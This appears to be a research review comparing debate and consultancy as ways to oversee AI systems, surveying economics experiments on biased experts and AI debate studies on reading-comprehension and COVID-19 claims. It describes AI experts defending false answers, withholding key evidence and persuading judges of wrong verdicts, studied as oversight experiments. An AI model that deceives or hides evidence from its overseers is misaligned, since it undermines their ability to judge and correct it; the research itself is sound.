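When talk is cheap, a single biased expert reveals little, and a consultant who always wants the same verdict reveals nothing at all.

Adding an opponent does not help by itself. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be correct, that both experts know which one is, and that one expert wants verdict A while the other wants verdict B. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn pairs of messages into verdicts, the experts are playing a zero-sum game. They can send the same messages, with the same effect on the judge, whether A is true or false. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same expected payoffs, so the judge chooses A with the same probability $v$ in both cases. The judge's accuracy is then

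$$\tfrac12\,v + \tfrac12\,(1-v) = \tfrac12,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

To do better, the judge needs something that makes a true claim easier to support than a false one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied experts who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Any evidence that matters favours one side or the other, so one of two opposed experts always has a reason to present it. Vaccari (2021) describes the two extremes in *Competition in Costly Talk*. When experts have conflicting interests, the judge learns nothing if they can lie without penalty and everything if they cannot lie at all.

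Marco Battaglini (2002) showed that a judge can learn everything two advisers know, even from cheap talk, if the decision involves at least two issues. Suppose a legislator must decide how much to spend on a road and where to build it. One adviser wants the right budget but a route past their own house, and the other wants the right route but too large a budget. If the legislator follows each adviser only on the issue where that adviser is trustworthy, neither gains by lying. His result also covers many other combinations of biases, although the judge may have to combine the two recommendations in a more complicated way.

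### An experiment with a price on lying

Albertazzi and colleagues tested the middle ground, in which experts can lie but have to pay for it. The judge in their number game had to guess the sign of a number that only the experts saw, usually one fairly close to zero. One expert always wanted the guess "positive" and the other always wanted "negative". Each expert earned 1,200 points for the guess they wanted and 400 for the other one. The judge earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. An expert who saw the number $s$ and reported $r$ also paid a cost of

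$$c = \tfrac{25}{3}\,|s-r|.$$

Suppose the number is −10 and the expert who wants the guess to be "positive" reports 30. The expert loses 333 points for this lie but gains 800 if the guess is "positive". The lie therefore raises the expert's expected score if it increases the chance of that guess by more than 42 percentage points. A lie of more than 96 units can never raise the expert's expected score.

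That limit means even a single expert could reveal everything. If the judge guesses "positive" only after a report of 96 or more, an expert who sees a negative number cannot profit from reaching the threshold. But an expert who sees a 5 must also report 96 to convince the judge that the number is positive, at a cost of 758 points. With either one expert or two, there are also equilibria in which the judge is often misled, so theory could not predict which condition would do better.

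Vaccari considers full revelation by two experts implausible because the judge would have to read some unexpected reports as experts deliberately trying to harm themselves. Vaccari instead proposes an "adversarial equilibrium", in which experts sometimes exaggerate and the judge learns only part of the truth. With the payments in this experiment, the judge would follow whichever report was further from zero and be right 62% of the time.

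The 192 students played 30 rounds in randomly re-formed groups of three, half of them with one active expert and half with two. In the one-expert condition, the other expert sent no report but still earned 1,200 or 400 points depending on the guess. Judges' decisions affected two other people's earnings in both conditions, so sympathy for them should not bias the comparison. After every round, all three players saw the number, the reports, the guess and everyone's payoffs. Each student received €4 for taking part plus their average points from two randomly chosen rounds, at €1 per 100 points, and earned €11.93 on average.

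| | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Wrong guesses by the judge | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Spending on lies, per group and round | 85.9 points | 181.6 points |

Judges were only slightly more accurate with two experts than with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, because the margin of error would include an improvement of nearly six points even if all the guesses were independent.

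Judges were right 95% of the time when the experts' reports had the same sign and 49% of the time when the signs conflicted. Given the overall average, these figures imply that the reports agreed in slightly more than half of the rounds. They usually agreed because the expert with the truth against them had decided that lying was not worth the cost. The judges therefore benefited when one expert conceded, but could not tell who was lying when neither did.

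Judges might have done a little better by believing the report closer to zero when the two conflicted. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that this report was correct about 60% of the time. Liars had to report a number on the opposite side of zero from the truth, and they often went further than they needed to, while experts with the truth on their side could make a modest claim and lose nothing by it.

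Each active expert spent about as much on lying as the lone expert did, so total spending roughly doubled while the judges gained almost nothing. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that adversarial trials waste resources. An overseer of AI systems may not mind wasted effort as long as the judge reaches the right verdict. That judges gained so little is more worrying, because experts in a debate have to defend opposite answers. They can concede individual points but cannot agree on the verdict.

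### Judges who treat each issue separately

Two experts have a much better chance of informing the judge under Battaglini's theory, which Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested with 249 students in *Communication with multiple senders*. The judge had to find a target on each of two circles, marked in degrees. Both experts knew the targets and recommended a position on each circle, but each had their own preferred positions. Everyone earned $20 for a round that ended exactly where they wanted, minus $8 for every 45° of distance, with a minimum of $5. The main measure was efficiency, which is 0% if the judge learns nothing and 100% if the judge finds both targets.

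In the simplest version, each expert wanted the judge to choose the correct position on one circle and a position 60° off on the other. Judges were 77% efficient in the last five rounds. In 58 of 240 decisions, they chose the exact correct combination out of 129,600 possibilities.

Vespa and Wilson then changed the directions of the experts' biases. On circle 1, the experts now wanted positions 45° from the target in opposite directions. On circle 2, both wanted a position 45° clockwise of the target. Neither expert was trustworthy on either circle, but the judge could still work out both targets by comparing the recommendations. Suppose that expert X exaggerates by 30° on each circle and expert Y by 50°, each in the direction of their own bias.

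| | Circle 1 | Circle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100° | 200° |
| X recommends | 70° | 230° |
| Y recommends | 150° | 250° |
| Midpoint of the recommendations | 110° | 240° |
| Correction from the other circle | −10° | −40° |

The 80° gap on circle 1 is the sum of the two exaggerations, so the average exaggeration on circle 2, where both experts push the same way, is half of that, or 40°. The 20° gap on circle 2 is how much more Y exaggerates than X, and half of that, 10°, is the error in the midpoint on circle 1.

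The judges made almost no such corrections, and their efficiency fell to 56% in an intermediate version and 39% in the hardest. In the hardest version, the best response was to correct each circle by half the gap on the other, but the judges' estimated corrections were close to zero. They chose roughly the midpoint on circle 1 and subtracted about 29° from the midpoint on circle 2, which is sensible if each circle is treated by itself. Less predictable recommendations explain at most half of the lost efficiency, so much of the loss was due to the judges.

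A debate gives a judge many chances to make this sort of inference, since an expert who exaggerates one point has probably exaggerated others. People can make the simplest inferences of this kind. The judges in New York, for example, turned against an expert they had caught in an obvious lie. Vespa and Wilson's results suggest that people are much worse at using subtler signs.

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) gave judges an easier problem. The answer had only two parts, left or right and up or down, so a random guess was right 25% of the time. The 492 participants played 50 rounds, and the results below come from the last 30.

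| Game | Correct answers, one expert | Correct answers, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert is trustworthy on one part only if the other expert is honest, in some cases | 39% | 48% |
| Each expert is always trustworthy on one part | 45% | 73% |

The second expert helped in both games, but much more in the one where each expert had a clear reason to be honest about one part. Even in that game, the experts could also make recommendations about the part on which the judge should have ignored them. Lai and colleagues then returned to the harder game and let one expert speak only about left or right and the other only about up or down, which raised accuracy from 48% to 84%. This restriction helped far more than adding the second expert, which had raised accuracy in that game by nine points.

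But the advantage was fragile. When Lai and colleagues removed one of the four possible answers, the experts' messages could point to an answer that did not exist. In those cases, the judge knew that someone had lied but not who. The share of rounds in which the experts reported their parts honestly and the judge chose correctly fell from 84% to 50%.

### Two biased reports about one number

The second expert is less useful when there is only one issue. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2018), the judge had to choose a number close to a hidden one between 0 and 100. One expert wanted a choice 10 or 20 above the hidden number, depending on the treatment, and the other wanted a choice equally far below it. Unlike debaters, who each want a fixed outcome whatever the truth is, these experts want choices that depend on the hidden number. This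 makes full revelation possible in theory, even though lying carries no direct penalty.

How much the judge learns depends on how the judge responds when the experts disagree. Krishna and Morgan (2001) found an equilibrium in which the judge responds to each pair of conflicting reports in a way that makes lying unprofitable, so both experts tell the truth. In an earlier equilibrium, found by Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989), the judge ignores conflicting reports and chooses 50. This keeps the experts honest about very high and very low numbers, but the judge learns nothing about those in between.

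The participants behaved more like Gilligan and Krehbiel's judge. When the experts had the larger bias, judges chose a number within half a point of 50 in about 11% of rounds, although the hidden number was that close to 50 in only 0.5%. Some judges seem to have disregarded both reports when the experts disagreed. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that conflicting messages confuse judges and may cancel the benefit of a second expert.

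In this experiment, adding a second expert did not significantly improve the judges' payoffs. Their typical error (the root mean square distance from the hidden number) did fall, from 11.6 to 9.7 with the smaller bias and from 19.6 to 17.5 with the larger one. Each condition had only four independent groups, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of this size.

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, also found no benefit with experts who reported one after the other. Judges extracted the same amount of information whether the experts' biases pointed in the same direction or in opposite ones, and in both cases they extracted more than theory predicts. The experts exaggerated in a simple way, and the judges recognised this and adjusted for it.

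This may explain part of the gap between theory and experiment. In theory, a second expert helps a judge who would otherwise learn little, but in the laboratory a single expert already reveals more than theory predicts. Human consultants may likewise reveal more than an AI system would, in which case experiments with them would understate the value of adding an opponent.

Competition can also make experts less honest over time. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), each of two experts had a bias known only to that expert. They exaggerated increasingly as the rounds went on, and communication broke down. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the outcome as close to full revelation, which is hard to reconcile with this trend. An experiment that stopped after a few rounds might have made competition look much better.

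In an earlier study, Minozzi and Woon varied the wording of the instructions to influence how reluctant experts were to lie. By the last round, experts exaggerated persistently whichever wording they had read, and Minozzi and Woon concluded that competition crowds out the reluctance to lie. If experts lose this reluctance in debate but keep it in consultancy, a short experiment with inexperienced debaters will make debate look better than it is.

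In a market experiment, *Trust me* (2022), Agranov and colleagues had sellers describe the quality of their products to buyers. Sellers of poor products lied more when they had a competitor, even if lying was expensive for them, and both buyers and sellers ended up worse off. But these sellers described different products, so one seller's message could not contradict another's. In a debate, both experts make claims about the same question, and each gains from exposing the other's lies.

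### Evidence that experts cannot fake

Competition worked much better in *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), where experts chose what evidence to produce but could not falsify it. The computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and the judge had to guess its colour. Without evidence, the best guess was blue, which would be right 70% of the time.

A single expert wanted the judge to guess red. This expert did not know the colour either, but could choose a perfect detector, a noisy one or none at all. The noisy detector always showed red for a red ball and also showed red for 20% of blue balls. The judge saw which detector the expert had chosen and what it showed. After a red signal from the noisy detector, the probability that the ball was red was

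$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 68\%,$$

so the judge should guess red. The noisy detector showed red 44% of the time, while the perfect one did so only 30% of the time, and experts chose the noisy one in 66% of rounds.

In the other condition, a second expert who wanted the guess "blue" saw this evidence and could then use a detector with the opposite flaw. Correct guesses rose from 86% to 93%, so the judges made half as many errors. The stakes for the 197 students differed somewhat between the conditions, because a correct guess earned the judge 70 units with two experts and 50 with one. The higher reward could have made judges more careful, but it does not explain the whole result, since the evidence also improved. A judge who used the evidence perfectly would have been right 95.6% of the time with two experts and 87.9% with one.

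Most of that improvement came from the evidence the second expert added, and only 27% came from the original expert choosing better evidence because of the competition. The noisy detector remained the original expert's most popular choice, although its use fell by 18 percentage points. In theory, that expert should always have switched to the perfect detector, since an opponent could undermine anything less. The noisy detector was still worth using because opponents did not always respond in the most damaging way, and judges did not always follow them when they did. Wu and Ye found that the original experts earned as much with it as with the perfect detector.

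Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that full revelation is the usual outcome in theory when opposed experts choose such tests at the same time, provided they have a wide choice of tests. If they can choose from only a few, competition can reduce what the judge learns.

These experts had to show the judge whatever their detector displayed, whereas a debater who has read a story can leave out any passage that hurts their case. Experiments on voluntary disclosure are closer to debate in this respect, because the expert can stay silent but cannot lie. In theory, a judge facing a single expert should assume the worst about anything left unsaid, which would force the expert to reveal everything. Albertazzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2021) in which experts still withheld a good deal. They also cite Sheth (2021), who found that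 competing experts revealed significantly more and that judges did better as a result, although the experts still withheld some information.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial courts

Courts face a similar choice on a larger scale. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, while in an inquisitorial one the judge leads the investigation. This comparison is closer to debate versus direct answering than to debate versus consultancy, because the alternative to two biased experts is a judge who looks for the facts without them.

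Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, models an arbitrator who can either investigate alone or hear both sides. In the model, hearing both sides is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two sides. If the rest of the model carried over to debate, the advantage should be larger, since the judge in an oversight experiment knows far less than the experts.

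Two other models are less encouraging. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, by Emons and Fluet, lets the parties decide whether to testify. In equilibrium, they never both testify. A party speaks when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither speaks when the evidence is close to what the judge already expected. The judge can therefore learn from a party's silence. A debate removes this signal by making both experts argue in every case.

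*Adversarial Decision Making*, by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, is about parties who offer rival interpretations of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. When the court cannot perfectly tell which interpretation fits better, its decisions are biased. This could easily happen in a debate about a story, where both experts may quote the same sentence and disagree about what it implies.

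Researchers have also tested these procedures in the laboratory. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker varied the judicial process step by step to see how each change affected the evidence that came out. An experimenter would vary an oversight protocol in much the same way. Later courtroom experiments added penalties for lying.

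Albertazzi and colleagues describe two penalties for lying. In Block and Parker's *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), auditors enforced a rule against perjury, which included embellishing or inventing evidence. Offenders forfeited their entire potential payoff. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008, 2009) instead deducted a fixed sum for every false statement.

These penalties create different incentives. A fixed penalty of $2 would deter the lie in the earlier example, which raised an expert's chance of winning $10 from 30% to 45%, an average gain of $1.50. Under the perjury rule, the same lie is profitable only if the auditor has less than a one-third chance of catching it, since two-thirds of 45% is 30%. A fixed penalty is the same for a huge lie as for a small one, so experts who do lie have no reason to hold back. Albertazzi and colleagues' charge discourages huge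 lies but barely penalizes small ones, which were often enough to reverse the verdict because most of the numbers were close to zero.

All these penalties require someone to recognise a false statement. In the laboratory, the computer or an auditor can do this because the experimenter knows the truth. Someone overseeing an AI system on questions nobody else can answer would have to rely on the opponent to expose lies and on the judge to recognise when it has done so.

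### Which features a text debate shares

This table compares the reduction in errors across the experiments. The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but the pattern is still informative.

| Experiment | What limited the experts | Errors with one expert | Errors with two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertazzi and colleagues | Each lie cost money | 27.8% | 26.0% | 6% |
| Battaglini and colleagues, smaller bias | Nothing | 11.6 points | 9.7 points | 16% (not significant) |
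| Lai and colleagues, harder game | A shared interest in one part, depending in some cases on the other expert | 61% | 52% | 15% |
| Lai and colleagues, easier game | A shared interest in one part | 55% | 27% | 51% |
| Wu and Ye | Evidence could not be false | 14% | 7% | 50% |

The second expert helped most when judges had a simple reason to believe something they were told. In Wu and Ye's experiment, judges could believe the evidence because it was genuine. In the easier game of Lai and colleagues, they could believe each expert about one part of the answer because that expert had nothing to gain by lying about it. Charging experts for lying gave judges no such reason, because judges could not see whether an expert had paid.

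A text debate with checked quotations has part of the first of these advantages. A genuine quotation may still be unrepresentative, or mean something other than what the expert says it means, and everything outside the quotation marks is still cheap talk. An opponent matters most for claims about what is missing. No quotation can prove that a story never mentions a quarrel, but if an expert makes that claim falsely, an opponent can refute it by quoting the passage that mentions one, which nobody is there to do in consultancy.

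Each debater wants a particular answer to win, so debaters share no interest with the judge on any part of the verdict. The closest equivalent is an admission that hurts the debater's own case. Judges can usually believe such an admission, just as Albertazzi and colleagues' judges could rely on reports that agreed. However, zero-sum pay gives a debater little reason to make one, except to look honest or because the opponent would reveal the fact anyway.

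The order in which experts speak seems to matter less than what they can say. Experts took turns in both Minozzi and Woon's experiment and Wu and Ye's, but the second expert did not help in the former and helped a great deal in the latter. Albertazzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bayindir and colleagues (2020) in which two experts did not reveal significantly more than theory predicts, whether they spoke at the same time or in turn. If experts can send only numbers, the second speaker can only add another number, and a judge who hears 5 from one and −20 from the other has nothing to check. If they instead give two readings of the same passage, the judge can ask either expert for the sentence that comes next.

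## Does debate beat consultancy when the judge cannot see the evidence?

The experiments most similar to the protocols proposed for AI involve written arguments about a text. Four of them, from 2022 to 2024, draw on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In two, judges could skim the story, and debate did not help them. In the other two, judges saw only the passages the experts quoted, and human judges chose the correct answer about ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy.

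### Judges who could skim the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing site for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Each question about a story had a correct answer and a false one that had tempted earlier readers. A writer defended one of the two in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations from the story. Writers received $18 per story. Each time a judge chose an answer they had defended, they received another 10 cents if it was correct or 50 cents if it was false, because false answers are harder to defend. They earned about $21 an hour.

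The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and received 15 cents, plus 40 cents if they were right. In every condition, they could look through the whole story during those 90 seconds.

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 62.5–70.2% |
| The story and both sides' quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| The story, the quotations and the arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

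The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the false answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. These 21 did about as well as the judges who used the arguments.

One possible reason is that the writers never saw each other's work, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had new writers rebut the original arguments. They also gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and kept only the best 16 of 32 candidates. Judges could abstain, and at first the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure.

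Judges chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time when they saw no arguments, 72.8% when they saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they also saw the rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that abstaining was the best choice for judges who were less than 75% sure. The share of wrong answers was then 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

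The judges could see the story, which may explain this result. Five minutes is too short to read 5,000 words, but long enough to click on a quotation and read the surrounding paragraphs. The follow-up may have made the problem worse by keeping the candidates who had done best after seeing the story, since they may have needed arguments least. Poor writing seems a less likely reason, because the researchers read four of the stories and rated the arguments about them above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the rebuttals answered the opposing argument.

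Neither experiment included consultancy. Both compared quotations plus arguments against quotations alone, a baseline that is hard to beat because the quotations already came from two opposed writers.

### Hidden stories and human experts

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and let them decide when to stop, so experts always had to allow for another reply. They chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could answer. The 19 participants included university debaters, researchers and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

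| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant with human experts (p = 0.04) but not with GPT-4. Some questions were arguable or had a wrong answer key, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who knew the story would have scored about 92.5%.

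Judges' final confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after a debate. The two differed by 11 points on average, compared with 17 points after a consultancy with a person. Judges were still overconfident in debates where they were at least 95% sure, since they were right in only 88% of them.

The researchers picked one question because debate had succeeded on it and consultancy had failed, and they published transcripts from both protocols. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. A good quotation supports the false answer, because Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

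After the opening statements of the debate, the judge was 70% sure of the false answer. The honest expert then quoted a passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which the Cubans get the blame. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the false answer for eleven turns. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, then for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant supplied them and mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, but never quoted the passage about the planted invoice. The judge chose the false answer with 60% confidence but suspected the consultant was hiding something.

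### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the human debates and consultancies. The most common problem in consultancy, found in 52% of errors, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in debate, found in 46% of errors, was that the honest expert failed to use important evidence. Judges overlooked a clear argument by the honest side in 38% of debate errors, and in a third they stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had just persuaded them.

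Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful experts would make debate better and consultancy worse. A better honest debater would find the missing passage, while a better dishonest consultant would be harder to catch hiding it.

The percentages come from only 24 debates and 25 consultancies that the judge got wrong. Analysing these errors shows how better honest experts could help, but reveals little about the damage that better liars could do. A researcher who knows the story can see which quotation the honest expert should have used, but would have to invent the better lie that the dishonest expert could have told. Most of the dishonest debaters' missed chances would also be in debates that the judge got right, which the researchers did not analyse. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked winning strategies.

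Their other evidence about skill comes from comparing people with GPT-4, which was much worse at defending a false answer. When half the consultants defend true answers, judge accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a_T - a_F),$$

where $a_T$ is the rate at which judges accept true answers and $a_F$ the rate at which they accept false ones.

| Consultant | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Judge accuracy |
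|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% |
| Person | about 88% | 40% | 74% |

(The 88% follows from the other two figures for people.) People were more persuasive than GPT-4 both when honest and when lying, but their advantage was greater when lying. The formula also shows why persuasive consultants must eventually become a problem. If judges believed every consultant, both rates would be 100% and accuracy would be 50%. Persuasiveness does not push accuracy towards 50% in the same way in a debate, because the judge cannot believe both sides. Whether it helps or harms the judge there depends on whether the honest side or the liar gains more from it.

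However, the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence. Judges were six points more accurate with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate and six points less accurate in consultancy, but neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the human experts in ways other than skill. Its training had encouraged honesty, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story because it might then reveal the correct answer.

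### How firm is the New York result?

Debate between people beat consultancy by about ten points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 21. If judges had judged one more consultancy correctly, the p-value would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

That calculation also treats the 250 judgments as independent, but the result remained barely significant after allowing for differences between judges. The late start of consultancy is harder to correct for, because by then judges had more practice at debate and some participants had left while others had joined. The six researchers in the pool also knew what the experiment was meant to test, and any who expected consultants to mislead may have treated them differently. An advantage this close to the threshold for significance needed a second experiment, though none of this suggests that the true difference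 is zero.

### Language models argue and people judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of questions but had GPT-4-Turbo play the experts. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second copy of the model, without access to the story, rated most likely to win. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument in debates and 300 words per round in consultancies. Judges saw quotations in green if they matched the story exactly and in yellow if they did not.

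Each protocol had two versions. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In the static version, the judge only read a finished transcript. (GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in static consultancies.)

The researchers recruited 30 judges through a referral-based platform and paid them $35 an hour. The judges practised for a week on easier questions, seeing the correct answers afterwards, and for a week on harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept 21 judges, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. They ignored accuracy on the harder questions because they wanted a method that would also work without an answer key.

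During practice, judges saw a quadratic score meant to encourage honest probabilities. The score confused them, and many thought the best strategy was always to report maximum confidence. The researchers removed it, told judges to report how sure they really were, and had them play an online game that teaches people to do so.

After five weeks of trial runs, the main test included 953 judgments on 47 questions, about 240 for each of the four versions. Judges received no feedback. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On 24 other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate's advantage was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and borderline in the interactive one (p = 0.048).

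Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This helps to explain the failures of 2022, when judges read a fixed number of arguments and could not ask questions. Judges of static debates worked under the same restrictions and still scored 88%, so hiding the story from judges probably mattered more than letting them take part. The different baselines matter too, since Khan and colleagues did not ask people to judge from quotations alone.

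In a sample of 161 wrong verdicts, the causes of error were much the same as in New York. In 74% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the wrong debates, the honest expert had chosen its quotations poorly. Discarding static-debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence would have left 65% of them, and 94% of those were correct. Pooling the verdicts of up to six judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%.

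This is better evidence than the New York result because the same people judged both protocols over the same weeks and in random order. But the two experiments are not fully independent. They drew on the same collection of questions, and Samuel Bowman is an author of both and of the two from 2022. The 21 judges also gave several verdicts on each of only 47 questions, so the experiment provides less evidence about how results vary from one story to another.

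The researchers could have tuned their prompts until debate won, but their trial runs make this unlikely. Debate beat consultancy in every run that compared them, and accuracy in static debates was always between 86% and 92%. The first run did not select the most persuasive arguments, and it used a GPT-4 model with the same name as the one that produced only 78% accuracy in the New York debates. The improvement must have come from something else, such as better prompts, more carefully trained judges or easier questions.

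### Does debate improve as the experts become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues tested this mainly with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They created 20 debaters of varying strength from several language models and ran a tournament in which each debater defended both true and false answers. They used the results to give each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When copies of the same debater debated each other, the judge was more accurate if that debater had a higher rating.

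Consultancy showed the opposite trend, partly because of the judge. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York researchers says that this model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge cannot score much above 50%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 54% in consultancy. The New York group therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges again became more accurate as debaters improved, and debate was the only protocol with a significant improvement. Accuracy in single-turn consultancy also rose slightly with stronger consultants, but not significantly. The claim that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate has therefore held up better than the claim that more skilled consultants make them less accurate.

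There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker experts, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, on 32 new questions. The judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the runs with GPT-4. The weaker models also deceived judges less often when acting as consultants. Both results fit the theory, but the GPT-4 runs used different questions. People were also about equally accurate with the two weak models even though the models' ratings were 139 points apart, so people and model judges may be persuaded by different things.

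### Do the judges need the arguments or just the quotations?

In the New York experiment, human debates showed the judge 3.5% of the average story, while human consultancies showed 5.8%, so debate's benefit does not come from revealing more of the story. Debate adds evidence chosen by the opposing debater.

Debate also adds rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates their effect from that of hearing a second expert by using double consultancy, in which neither expert responds to the other. The scores below are from a model judge.

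| Protocol | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was nine points better than single consultancy on both sets of questions. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of this gain on the easier questions and a little over five points of it on the harder ones, leaving almost four for the rebuttals. Judges were also as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, which also suggests that rebuttals contributed little.

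Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the quotations, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They let the experts use only verified quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations mainly helped the dishonest side. This agrees with the 2022 experiments, where people did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

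Most of debate's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from genuine evidence selected by two opponents. This fits Wu and Ye's economics experiment, in which a second expert halved the judges' errors, mostly by adding evidence that could not be false.

Arguments may still matter more to people than to a model. The passage about the planted invoice in "The Cool War" means little to a judge who does not know who Pashkov is or why he needs a scapegoat. Arguments can also replace quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more than debaters because nobody had reason to trust their unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent does not dispute it. Their debaters achieved higher accuracy with 61% as much quoted text. But neither experiment with hidden stories showed people the quotations without the arguments, so how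 much the arguments help a human judge is still unknown.

Quotations help only if the judge pays attention to whether they are genuine. When Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified, their model judge was just as accurate as before. It began to discount unverified quotations only after the researchers rewrote its instructions. A genuine quotation can still mislead, as Pashkov's remark about a disturbance close to the United States did in the consultancy.

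Some true answers are also hard to support with a short extract. This was a factor in 26% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. They expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest expert could invent a different story in which the false answer is right. For questions about software, Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could run the program and show the judge the result. It is less clear what a debater could show when the answer depends on a pattern across thousands of examples, or on an intuition that a specialist cannot put into words.

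## Does debate correct judges who already hold a belief?

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges had almost no information before the experts spoke. Someone who oversees an AI system on questions of medicine or law will usually have an opinion already, and may be able to look things up. A good protocol has to protect that opinion from a persuasive liar if it is right, and change the judge's mind if it is wrong. Two recent experiments recorded what judges believed before they heard any argument, and a third gave judges a belief by showing them the answer of a system they knew was right most of the time.

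### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States, paying them about $16 an hour, and chose 68 with definite views on COVID-19 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

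The judges then assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the experts for three rounds and could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Judges could question the experts but not open the sources. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the exchange.

| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
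|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

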